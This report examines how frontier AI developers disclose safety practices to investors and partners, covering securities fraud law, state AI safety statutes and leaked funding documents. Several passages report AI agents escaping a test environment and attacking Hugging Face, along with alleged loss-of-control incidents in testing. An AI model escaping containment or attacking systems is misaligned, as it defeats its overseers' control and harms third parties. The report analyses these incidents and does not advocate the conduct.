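# Voluntary disclosure of AI safety practices to investors and partners

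## Who tells whom about AI safety, and in which documents

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell shares to investors, rent computing power from cloud providers, and license their models to distributors and to businesses that build products on them. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners that include Amazon and Google, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anyone who signs a deal that large has reason to ask how the developer keeps its models from doing serious harm. As long as the developer is a private company, no rule prescribes what it must tell its investors, so it may give them a full account, a single slide, a sentence in a contract, or nothing.

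A developer's safety practices are what it does to test for, prevent and respond to serious harm from its models. They include tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, security against model theft, incident handling, and rules for deciding whether to release a model, delay it or stop work on it. The bill text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

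Investors may care about the public, but they also want to know whether a safety failure could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed product. Securities lawyers call a fact material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would probably consider it when making a decision, so a safety problem can be material even when it is far from catastrophic.

### What developers publish

Most of what outsiders know about safety practices comes from documents that developers publish on their own websites. One such document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR, a research organization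 that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twenty companies had promised to publish a framework, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four later, so some of them had not yet done so.

OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" level for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to release a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For an investor, the passages on when to halt development or deployment are probably the most important in any framework, because they are promises to forgo revenue. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

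A system card covers one model, and the developer publishes the two together. The card describes the tests the developer ran, the safeguards it added and the failures it knows of.

Investors and partners can read public documents such as safety frameworks and system cards for free. A private document can add detail that the developer withholds from the public. It can also contain a statement to a named counterparty, who may be able to hold the developer to it. Neither the public documents nor most of what a developer tells investors in private automatically comes with assurance, which is an independent party's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a claim is true.

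### Registered sales and private placements

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares must register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. For a first public listing, the company normally files a registration statement on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, a public document that describes the business, its finances and its risk factors (things that could harm the investment). SEC staff review and comment on the draft, and the company must publish the document before it markets the shares. Form S-1 has no heading for AI safety, but the company must describe its material risks. Anthropic, for instance, warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight mechanisms.

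A private placement is a sale of securities to selected investors under an exemption from registration. If all the buyers are "accredited" (chiefly institutions, and individuals above set levels of wealth or income), SEC rules don't specify what the company must tell them. The company typically files only a short notice with its name and the size of the sale. It may also write an offering memorandum, which describes the company and its risks much as a prospectus does, but the SEC does not review it and the public does not see it.

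A company can sell shares publicly and privately at the same time. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each and raised a further $26 billion in a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, as Khaleej Times reported. Google was already a computing partner of Anthropic, so one company can be both investor and partner and may learn about safety through either relationship. Buyers in the private placement could also read a public prospectus, which investors in Anthropic's earlier rounds did not have.

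### A funding round from the first slides to the later updates

Private frontier developers keep the documents from their multibillion-dollar funding rounds confidential, but the usual sequence of such a round is well established and shows where safety could come up.

The developer starts with a pitch deck, a set of slides that it shows to prospective investors, often before anyone has signed a confidentiality agreement. In the deck, it might name its head of safety, mention its published safety framework, or present safety as a reason large businesses buy the product. Dozens of people may see the deck and any of them could pass it on, so the developer has good reason to leave out anything it has not already made public.

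Investors who stay interested sign a confidentiality agreement and gain access to the data room, an online folder of company documents. They then carry out due diligence, the inquiry that an investor or partner makes before signing. The company could share its most detailed safety information at this stage, including unpublished test results, incident logs, reports by outside security testers, letters from regulators, and board minutes on a delayed release. Investors can also send written questions or interview staff, but what they learn about safety depends on someone asking. The lead investor, who negotiates the terms, usually investigates most thoroughly, and smaller investors tend to rely on that work without seeing all of it.

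Many private rounds have no offering memorandum, but if the developer writes one, it goes to everyone who receives the offer. Safety would appear mainly among the risk factors, where the company might warn that criminals could misuse a model, that a model could act outside its operators' control, or that the company's own framework could force it to hold back a product. A risk factor describes what could go wrong and can be accurate without explaining what the company does about it.

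The purchase agreement is the contract of sale, and normally only its parties and their advisers see it. It contains representations, which are statements of fact that the party making them is liable for if they are false, and covenants, which are promises to do or not do something. Representations usually cover accounts, ownership of intellectual property, lawsuits and compliance with law. An investor could also ask for one on safety, for example that the developer has followed its published framework for the past two years, or has listed every incident of a defined kind in a schedule to the contract. A covenant could require the developer to tell investors before it weakens the framework.

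After the closing, investors receive updates. The information rights in their contracts usually cover financial statements and budgets, and companies often reserve these rights for larger shareholders. These updates would include an incident report only if the contract requires it or the developer chooses to send it. An investor with a board seat may hear more, but a director owes the company confidentiality and cannot simply pass the news on. Someone who buys shares later from an employee, or through a fund, may see none of these documents.

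### The same path for a partner

The process is shorter for a cloud provider or business customer. The two sides first sign a confidentiality agreement. The partner's security and legal staff then send a questionnaire and may also ask for test reports. Finally, the two sides agree on a contract that allocates duties and liability. The partner's own customers generally see none of this material. After that, the partner learns about safety mainly through incident notices, which the contract requires within a set time after certain events.

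Whether a developer must tell customers about an incident then depends on how the contract defines one. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI stated that the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a contract requires notice only when an event affects the customer's data or interrupts the service, a developer could comply without telling its customers about an incident like the one OpenAI described.

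### What "voluntary" means

In this report, disclosure is voluntary when no rule dictates whether the developer makes it, in what form, or how completely. An investor can still withhold its money until the developer answers its questions, and the law against fraud applies to whatever the developer tells it. Developers also have duties to disclose safety information to other audiences, and those duties have grown quickly.

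California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that it intended "to create more transparency". Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and regularly send the state summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

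New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those larger developers must publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments with each new model. Under the bill text, they can use a system card for the summary. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law, so investors could not obtain them through a records request.

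*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Legislature, 2026) requires a privately held developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50 percent or more. The section does not require developers to tell these investors anything about safety. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (New York State Legislature) forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general enforces this ban, and the act gives investors no right to sue.

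The European Union comes closest to regulating what developers tell their partners. Its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give firms that build the model into their own products information on its capabilities and limits. Part of the disclosure to a European software company that licenses a model is therefore mandatory. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show compliance, goes further for the most capable models by having signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

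None of these laws requires a private company to include a safety section in the documents it gives investors. Company law imposes a weaker duty. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. Delaware, where both are incorporated, requires such a company to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted that benefit. The statute does not list safety topics that the statement must cover.

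### Who is listed and who is private in December 2026

Until this year, the frontier developers outside the big technology groups were all private companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have traded publicly for years. SpaceX acquired xAI early in 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, raising about $75 billion, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers (2026). Anthropic was the first frontier developer to list, as press reports say, only if one excludes xAI, which is now part of a larger listed company.

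OpenAI remains private. It said on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, answered "I think so" when asked in November whether the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). The draft is available to SEC staff but not to the public. Announcements of this kind disclose very little. Anthropic's announcement of its own draft is two paragraphs long and doesn't mention the share price, the number of shares or risk. OpenAI has meanwhile continued to raise money privately, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money.

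### How outsiders find out

Most of the evidence on private documents comes from journalists, who usually rely on unnamed people close to a deal. In October 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI had been presenting investors with annualized revenue of $50 billion and a projection of $70 billion by the end of the year. The Paypers relayed those figures along with remarks on price cuts, but nothing on safety. Any discussion of safety in the same meetings could easily have gone unreported, because sources pass on what affects a valuation and financial reporters ask about it.

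Readers can also use one leak to correct another when both include comparable numbers. By early December the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting that OpenAI's revenue had stayed roughly flat through November, about 20 percent below its internal goal, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). Readers can seldom check safety claims against a second source in this way unless a regulator or a court gets involved.

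California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its experimental testing while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had disclosed 27 publicly. The state pleads these allegations "on information and belief", and a plaintiff selects the facts that hurt the defendant. The two figures do not show how many of the incidents OpenAI's investors or cloud partners knew about.

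The surviving evidence therefore overrepresents companies that are famous, in legal trouble or about to go public. A developer that answered its investors' questions thoroughly and had no accident afterwards would leave little public record of its answers.

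## The law that applies when no form is prescribed

A private developer that tells its investors nothing about safety usually breaks no American securities law. If it tells them something false, or something true that misleads because of what it leaves out, it may be committing fraud. Investors are therefore better protected against misleading statements than against silence, so a careful lawyer will advise the developer to limit what it says about safety.

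### What an exempt sale requires

Large private funding rounds in the United States commonly rely on Rule 506 of Regulation D, the SEC's main set of exemptions for private placements. *Regulation D*, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, lets a company raise any amount this way without giving accredited investors any written information. The company must file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale.

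A company that also sells to non-accredited buyers under Rule 506(b) must give them much of what a registration statement would contain, so far as it is material to understanding the business. The rule allows up to 35 such buyers in any 90-day period. A frontier developer can avoid this requirement by selling only to accredited investors, such as funds, companies and wealthy individuals, though in a note to the rule the SEC suggests that companies consider giving them the same information. The developer's own staff may have a better claim to information than its investors do. Under Rule 701, a separate exemption for employee shares, a private company that sells its staff more than $10 million of securities in a year must tell them about the risks of the investment.

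Rule 506(b) also gives each buyer the chance to ask questions before paying, but only about the terms of the offering and whatever the buyer needs to verify the information that the rule requires the company to provide. In a round with only accredited investors, the rule requires no such information, so a fund that asks about failed safety tests probably has no legal right to an answer. Rule 506(c), which lets a company advertise its offer if all the buyers are accredited, doesn't include even this limited right to ask questions.

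In practice, companies nearly always disclose something. For *Evidence on the Use of Disclosure Documents in Private Securities Offerings*, Vollmer (2020) interviewed 11 lawyers who had together worked on more than 3,300 private sales to accredited investors in five years. They reported that disclosure ranged from a document of up to 200 pages, modeled on Form S-1, to little more than access to company records. Venture capital firms tended to get the least material written for the offering, and usually relied on a data room and the representations in the purchase agreement, with any exceptions listed in a schedule. The sample was small and the interviews predate the largest AI funding rounds, but the pattern suggests that a frontier developer's most sophisticated investors may never receive a written description of its risks.

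Vollmer gives two reasons why companies disclose without a duty to do so. Buyers want information before they set a price, and the company wants a record that it provided enough information in case someone later accuses it of misleading buyers. Companies want this record because an exemption from registration does not exempt them from the antifraud rules, as the SEC reminds them in the first paragraph of Regulation D.

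### What an investor would have to prove

The most important of those rules is Rule 10b-5, which applies to both private and public companies. The eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* gives the full text. The rule makes it unlawful, in connection with buying or selling a security, to make an untrue statement of a material fact or to omit a material fact needed to keep other statements from misleading. It also bans fraudulent schemes and practices more generally.

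An investor who sues under the rule must prove a material misstatement or omission, intent, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Rules That a Drug's Adverse Event Reports May Be Material to Investors* (2011), by the law firm Jones Day. Suppose a developer tells a fund during due diligence that it ran its full set of biological-weapons tests on every model before release, when it had skipped the tests for one model to meet a launch date. The fund buys shares and later wants its money back.

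The fund first has to show that the developer made the statement and that it was false. An email or a written answer in the data room would prove that the statement was made, but a remark in a meeting is harder to prove. The claim about testing is a good one to sue on because it describes a past event. A promise to test every future model would be harder to sue on, because it would be fraudulent only if the developer didn't mean it at the time, not if it changed its mind later. Many commitments in safety frameworks are promises of this kind. Opinions such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate" are also difficult, although the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registered shares, that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it.

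The misstated fact must also be material. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Skipping a safety test on the flagship product would probably be material, but skipping one on an obsolete model that few customers used might not be.

Proving intent is often the hardest part. The fund must show that the developer meant to deceive it or, in most federal courts, that the developer was reckless about the truth. The safety team may have known about the skipped tests while the executive who spoke to the fund did not, and courts disagree about when to hold a company liable for knowledge scattered among its employees. Under a 1995 statute, the fund's complaint must set out facts that support a strong inference of intent. The evidence would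 be in the developer's internal documents, which the fund ordinarily can't demand until a judge has decided that the case may go ahead.

The fund must then show that it relied on the statement. For shares that trade on an open market, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) lets courts presume reliance, because the market price reflects public information and everyone who trades relies on the price. The Court contrasted such markets with face-to-face deals, where the question is how the individual investor used the information. A private round is a face-to-face deal, so the fund would need evidence of its own reliance, such as an investment memo that mentions the tests. Many purchase agreements also contain a clause in which the buyer confirms that it relied only on the statements in the contract. Courts differ on how much weight to give such a clause in a federal fraud case,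 but once the fund has signed one, a claim based on a reassuring slide in a pitch deck may be very weak.

Finally, the fund must have lost money because of the lie. If the untested model never causes trouble and the developer's valuation keeps rising, the fund would struggle to show any loss to recover.

Government agencies have less to prove than private plaintiffs. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss, and under section 17(a) of the Securities Act, another antifraud provision, it can bring some cases for negligence alone. States can also pursue fraud in Rule 506 offerings, although federal law stops them from reviewing those offerings in advance, according to an SEC staff answer reproduced in PwC's *Section 260. Rule 506*. In New York, the attorney general can bring a civil securities fraud case without proving intent.

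Investors in a registered offering are also better off because they can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act over a false statement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic's public shareholders have had this remedy since its listing in November. The investors who funded it privately before then did not have this remedy when they bought.

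### Silence, half-truths and vague praise

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulfur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41 percent. An investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the threat.

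The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. That part applies to lies and to half-truths, which are true statements that leave out critical qualifications. An investor who claims that a company left something out must therefore identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court left open whether the rule's bans on fraudulent schemes and practices could cover pure omissions.

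Macquarie's investors could not sue over silence alone, even though it was a public company with a duty to report known trends. The Court noted that the SEC can enforce its own disclosure requirements when private investors cannot. A privately held frontier developer is usually not subject to such a requirement.

A developer whose agents have twice escaped from a test environment has probably not violated Rule 10b-5 if it says nothing about testing to a prospective investor. If it says that no agent has ever escaped, it has lied. If it says that it runs all its agents in isolated environments under constant monitoring, the statement might describe the setup accurately, but an investor would conclude that the isolation worked. That is a half-truth, and if the escapes are material, the developer has to mention them or drop the claim.

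The distinction matters for safety frameworks because a developer that has published one has already made a statement about its safety practices. If it puts the framework in the data room knowing that staff have stopped following part of it, an investor could argue that the document implied compliance. The developer would answer that the framework describes a policy, not how well anyone follows it. The outcome would probably depend on the wording, since "we test every model before release" is much easier to attack than "we aim to test".

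Silence can also be unlawful when a company has a special duty to speak. A developer that gave a true answer in March and learns in April that the answer is no longer true may need to correct it before the sale closes. Several courts have held that a company buying back its own shares must either disclose material facts or not buy, which could affect a developer that repurchases stock from employees.

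Judges call vague praise puffery and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim based on a health insurer's general statements that it had policies and procedures for complying with regulations. "We take safety seriously" is even vaguer. It contains no factual claim that an investor could show to be false, and almost every company in the industry could say it.

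Courts are less forgiving when a company backs up praise of itself with factual claims. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that Massey had misled them about its safety record, which it had supported with published accident rates. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. A frontier developer that gives investors a count of incidents or a pass rate on security tests is closer to Massey's position than to Cigna's. Developers therefore have an incentive to withhold the statements that would help investors most, because those statements also expose them to lawsuits.

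### Weighing probability against magnitude

Materiality is fairly simple to judge when an event has already happened and its cost is known, but most serious AI risks are events that may never happen. In *Basic*, a company had publicly and falsely denied being in talks about a merger, which also might never have gone through. The Supreme Court adopted an approach that lower courts had developed for uncertain events, which balances the probability that the event will occur against its anticipated magnitude for the company.

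A simple calculation shows how this might work for AI safety. Suppose that a developer worth $850 billion faces a 2 percent chance each year of a safety failure that would cost it $40 billion in damages, fines and lost sales. The expected loss is

0.02 × $40 billion = $0.8 billion a year,

or about 0.1 percent of the company's value. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could persuade itself that the risk is too small to mention.

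Small changes in the question change the answer a great deal. Over five years, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. If the risk continues indefinitely and an investor discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, the expected losses are worth $8 billion today, almost 1 percent of the company's value. If the failure would wipe out the company, the expected loss in a single year is $17 billion, or 2 percent.

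Courts don't treat any of these figures as decisive. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a chapter summary for students, points out that the Supreme Court never said how large the product of probability and magnitude must be. Jurors who know that an accident happened may also overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, so a developer can't rely on them to accept its estimate of 2 percent.

The Court also rejected the company's proposed rule in *Basic* that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure, because materiality depends on all the circumstances and no single fact can settle it. It agreed with an earlier judge that talks about a merger in which a small company would disappear can become material unusually early, even though most such talks fail, because such a merger is the most important event that can happen to the company. By analogy, a small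 chance of a disaster that would end a developer's business might be material when the same chance of a $40 billion loss would not. This is an inference from a merger case, and courts have not yet settled how that case applies to AI.

Auditors traditionally let errors pass if they came to less than 5 percent of net income, according to Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements*. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff accepted 5 percent as a first step but objected to relying exclusively on such thresholds and wanted auditors to consider the circumstances as well. The guidance, as printed in the Federal Register (1999), covers only financial statements, so it doesn't directly govern what a developer says about safety. It does make it harder to argue that anything below a fixed percentage is automatically immaterial.

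The closest precedent for safety incidents is a case about Zicam, a cold remedy that made up about 70 percent of Matrixx Initiatives' sales, according to the US government's brief in the SEC's *Matrixx Initiatives Inc v Siracusano*. Matrixx received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell, did not disclose them, and told investors that its business was growing strongly. When investors sued, the company argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 9–0 and let the case proceed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

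Brecher, in the law journal article *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, notes that for complaints to be material, the Court required "something more" than their existence, which could come from their source, content and context. A frontier developer therefore can't dismiss a handful of incidents just because they are too few to yield a reliable failure rate. If the developer's own researchers consider an agent's escape a sign of a general flaw, that escape could matter more than fifty minor ones.

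Materiality also depends on what investors already know. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only a minority of its loss-of-control incidents. If the undisclosed incidents closely resembled the disclosed ones, learning about them might not have changed an investor's view much. The case for materiality would be far stronger if they were more serious, or if the total showed that a problem OpenAI had presented as occasional was routine.

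### Cases over false claims about AI

American authorities have brought fraud cases against founders who misled private investors about AI, a practice often called AI-washing. In June 2024 the SEC sued Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, a startup that claimed to use AI to help employers find candidates from underrepresented groups. It alleged that she raised at least $21 million while lying about Joonko's customers, revenue and number of candidates, and that she gave a suspicious investor forged bank statements and contracts.

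In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, and the SEC filed a parallel civil case. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human involvement. According to prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

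Joonko's alleged lies were about its business and Nate's were about what its product could do, so neither case concerned safety. But both show that founders can face fraud charges for what they tell a small group of professional investors in a private fundraising. A case about safety would be harder to bring, because experts may disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate, while it is easier to check whether a person or a program placed an order.

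Private lawsuits over statements about AI are also increasing. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports 7 securities class actions over false or misleading statements on AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in roughly the first three quarters of 2025. The paper describes the growth as nearly exponential, but three small numbers are weak evidence for that. Class actions are also a poor guide to lawsuits against private companies, because the presumption of reliance that makes them practical depends on a public market.

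### California's ban on false safety statements

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. This applies whether or not anyone buys a share. The law also prohibits developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

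The ban's wording isn't limited to public statements, so it appears to cover a pitch deck or an answer in due diligence. The attorney general would not need to show that an investor relied on the statement or lost money. This makes the ban a better fit for safety claims than Rule 10b-5, at least as written. It would cover the earlier example of the developer that skipped its biological-weapons tests, if the false claim was material.

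Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law. They apply to the larger developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is trivial next to a funding round of several billion dollars. Investors get no compensation. A false statement about a lesser danger, such as a leak of customer data, may fall outside the ban because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The attorney general also has to find out about a false statement, which is unlikely if only the developer and a few funds have seen it.

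### What a public benefit corporation owes its stockholders

Delaware requires public benefit corporations to issue a statement every two years, and this is the only regular report on a company's wider conduct that private investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are entitled to. Under section 366 of the state's corporation law, the statement must cover the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The board must state its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives.

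The board chooses the objectives and the standards. A developer could report its spending on safety research and the number of papers it published, and leave out its incidents. It doesn't have to hire an outside auditor or use a recognized standard, and it doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. The duty is stronger than anything in Regulation D, though, because the statement must go to every stockholder and contain facts. If those facts are false and someone buys shares relying on them, Rule 10b-5 could also apply.

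Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, so it should have sent its stockholders at least two of these statements by now. OpenAI's business became one only in October 2025, so its first statement may not be due until late 2027. Neither company appears to have published a statement. An investor who has received one may be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Stockholders who want more can demand to inspect company records under section 220 of the same law. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement, and must show a credible basis for their suspicion. Press reports of a serious incident might be enough. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can normally obtain to a list of formal documents, including board minutes, materials directors received for their decisions, and recent communications to stockholders. A safety report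 the board received before approving a release could be on this list, but engineers' incident logs and internal messages usually would not be. The company can also require the stockholder to keep the records confidential.

Inspection is useful partly because it comes before a lawsuit, when a plaintiff in a federal fraud case has no other access to internal documents. Suing over the public benefit is much harder. Stockholders who claim that directors failed to balance the public benefit against profit must together own at least 2 percent of a private company's shares. For OpenAI, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is $25 billion of stock. In a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough. People who invested through a fund set up to hold a developer's shares generally have none of these rights against the developer, because the fund is the stockholder.

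## What private financing documents have said about safety

The clearest evidence of what frontier developers tell investors about safety comes from OpenAI and Anthropic documents. Journalists obtained some of these, and OpenAI published parts of others. The documents cover the companies' missions, who controls the companies and who is suing them. The parts that outsiders have described contain no safety test results.

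### An investment "in the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) showed excerpts from the partnership's paperwork. All investors and employees signed agreements that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of the nonprofit's principles, came before their own returns.

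In the best-known sentence, on the cover sheet of the partnership agreement, OpenAI advised investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI quoted the sentence in its 2020 Form 990, the tax return that American charities must make public. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reported that in September 2025, after the partnership had ended, the sentence was still in the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company. It appeared with a warning that nobody could be sure what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at most tasks. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI also displayed the notice on its website.

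The notice warned investors that the nonprofit's board could put safety ahead of profit. If the board had held back a profitable model because it thought the model unsafe, an investor who sued over the lost profit would have had to overcome a signed agreement that allowed the decision. The 2019 announcement added rules that an outsider could check. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

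OpenAI named dangers in the announcement, including machines that pursue badly specified goals and malicious people who subvert deployed systems. But the notice gave investors no information about how the company tested for such dangers or who could stop a release.

The notice also gave investors no right to advance warning. Fortune (2023) reported that the board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 surprised OpenAI's venture capital investors, who had no board seats and had bought their shares through tender offers. The board reinstated Altman within days under pressure from employees and investors, so the investors had more influence in practice than a reader of the notice would have expected.

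OpenAI used a similar notice in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the agreement for a holding company for stakes in the business. A box marked "IMPORTANT" on the first page puts the mission ahead of profit, though the copy in circulation lacks the sentence about donations. The members included staff, as the terms on vesting and leaving employment show. The company could force out a member who broke the agreement's rules on using or disclosing information, and a departing member who did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days would lose their units. Employees are the shareholders most likely to know of a safety failure, and these terms gave them a financial reason to keep quiet about it. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested stakes.

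### What became of the mission

A promise to put the mission first is only as informative as the mission's wording, and OpenAI changed that wording often. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years of tax returns, the last of which removed all references to safety. The notice, by contrast, referred to "safe" AGI. However, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it had remained committed to the Charter's version of the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

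Investors evidently treated the disclosed governance terms as material. In the same letter, OpenAI complained that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of its unusual structure. It did raise money, but on the condition that it change the structure soon.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned the company whose agreement contained the notice into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept control under terms that OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Earlier that year, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, had objected that the new corporation's directors would not by default have the primary duty to the mission that the old operating agreement required. The final terms partly met this objection by requiring directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The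 old notice had given the mission priority on every question. It is unclear whether OpenAI's current shareholders receive any comparable notice.

### Anthropic's pitch decks

In early 2023, Anthropic was seeking money for its Series C, its third major funding round. TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarized TechCrunch's findings. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned a model called "Claude-next" that would be ten times as powerful as the models of the day. It estimated that the model would cost $1 billion to develop and require 10²⁵ operations.

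The most quoted claim in Anthropic's deck was that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics took this as a promise to race, from a company that presented itself as cautious. Because the deck asked investors to fund a billion-dollar model, the natural reading is that Anthropic hoped to be among the companies that nobody could catch. A milder reading is that "anyone" meant new entrants, and Anthropic planned only to keep pace with existing rivals such as OpenAI. On either reading, the claim matters for safety because a developer that expects a permanent advantage from being early has a strong reason not to delay a model.

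The summary's only mention of safety is a reference to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. When Anthropic publicly announced that it had raised $450 million in the round, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "products that put safety at the frontier". This difference is weak evidence that Anthropic talked about safety in public and about dominance in private, because TechCrunch's reporters were writing about a secret plan to overtake OpenAI and had little reason to mention any slide on safety research. The deck also predates Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, so it could not have cited one.

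Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked*, describes an earlier deck of ten slides in which Anthropic "led with safety, not capability". He offers the deck to paying subscribers of his newsletter and does not explain where he got it. He places it in late 2022 and before the $580 million Series B round, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement of that round in April 2022. The deck's origin is unconfirmed, but if it is genuine, it suggests that safety was a selling point when Anthropic had no product to show.

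### OpenAI's investor document of early 2026

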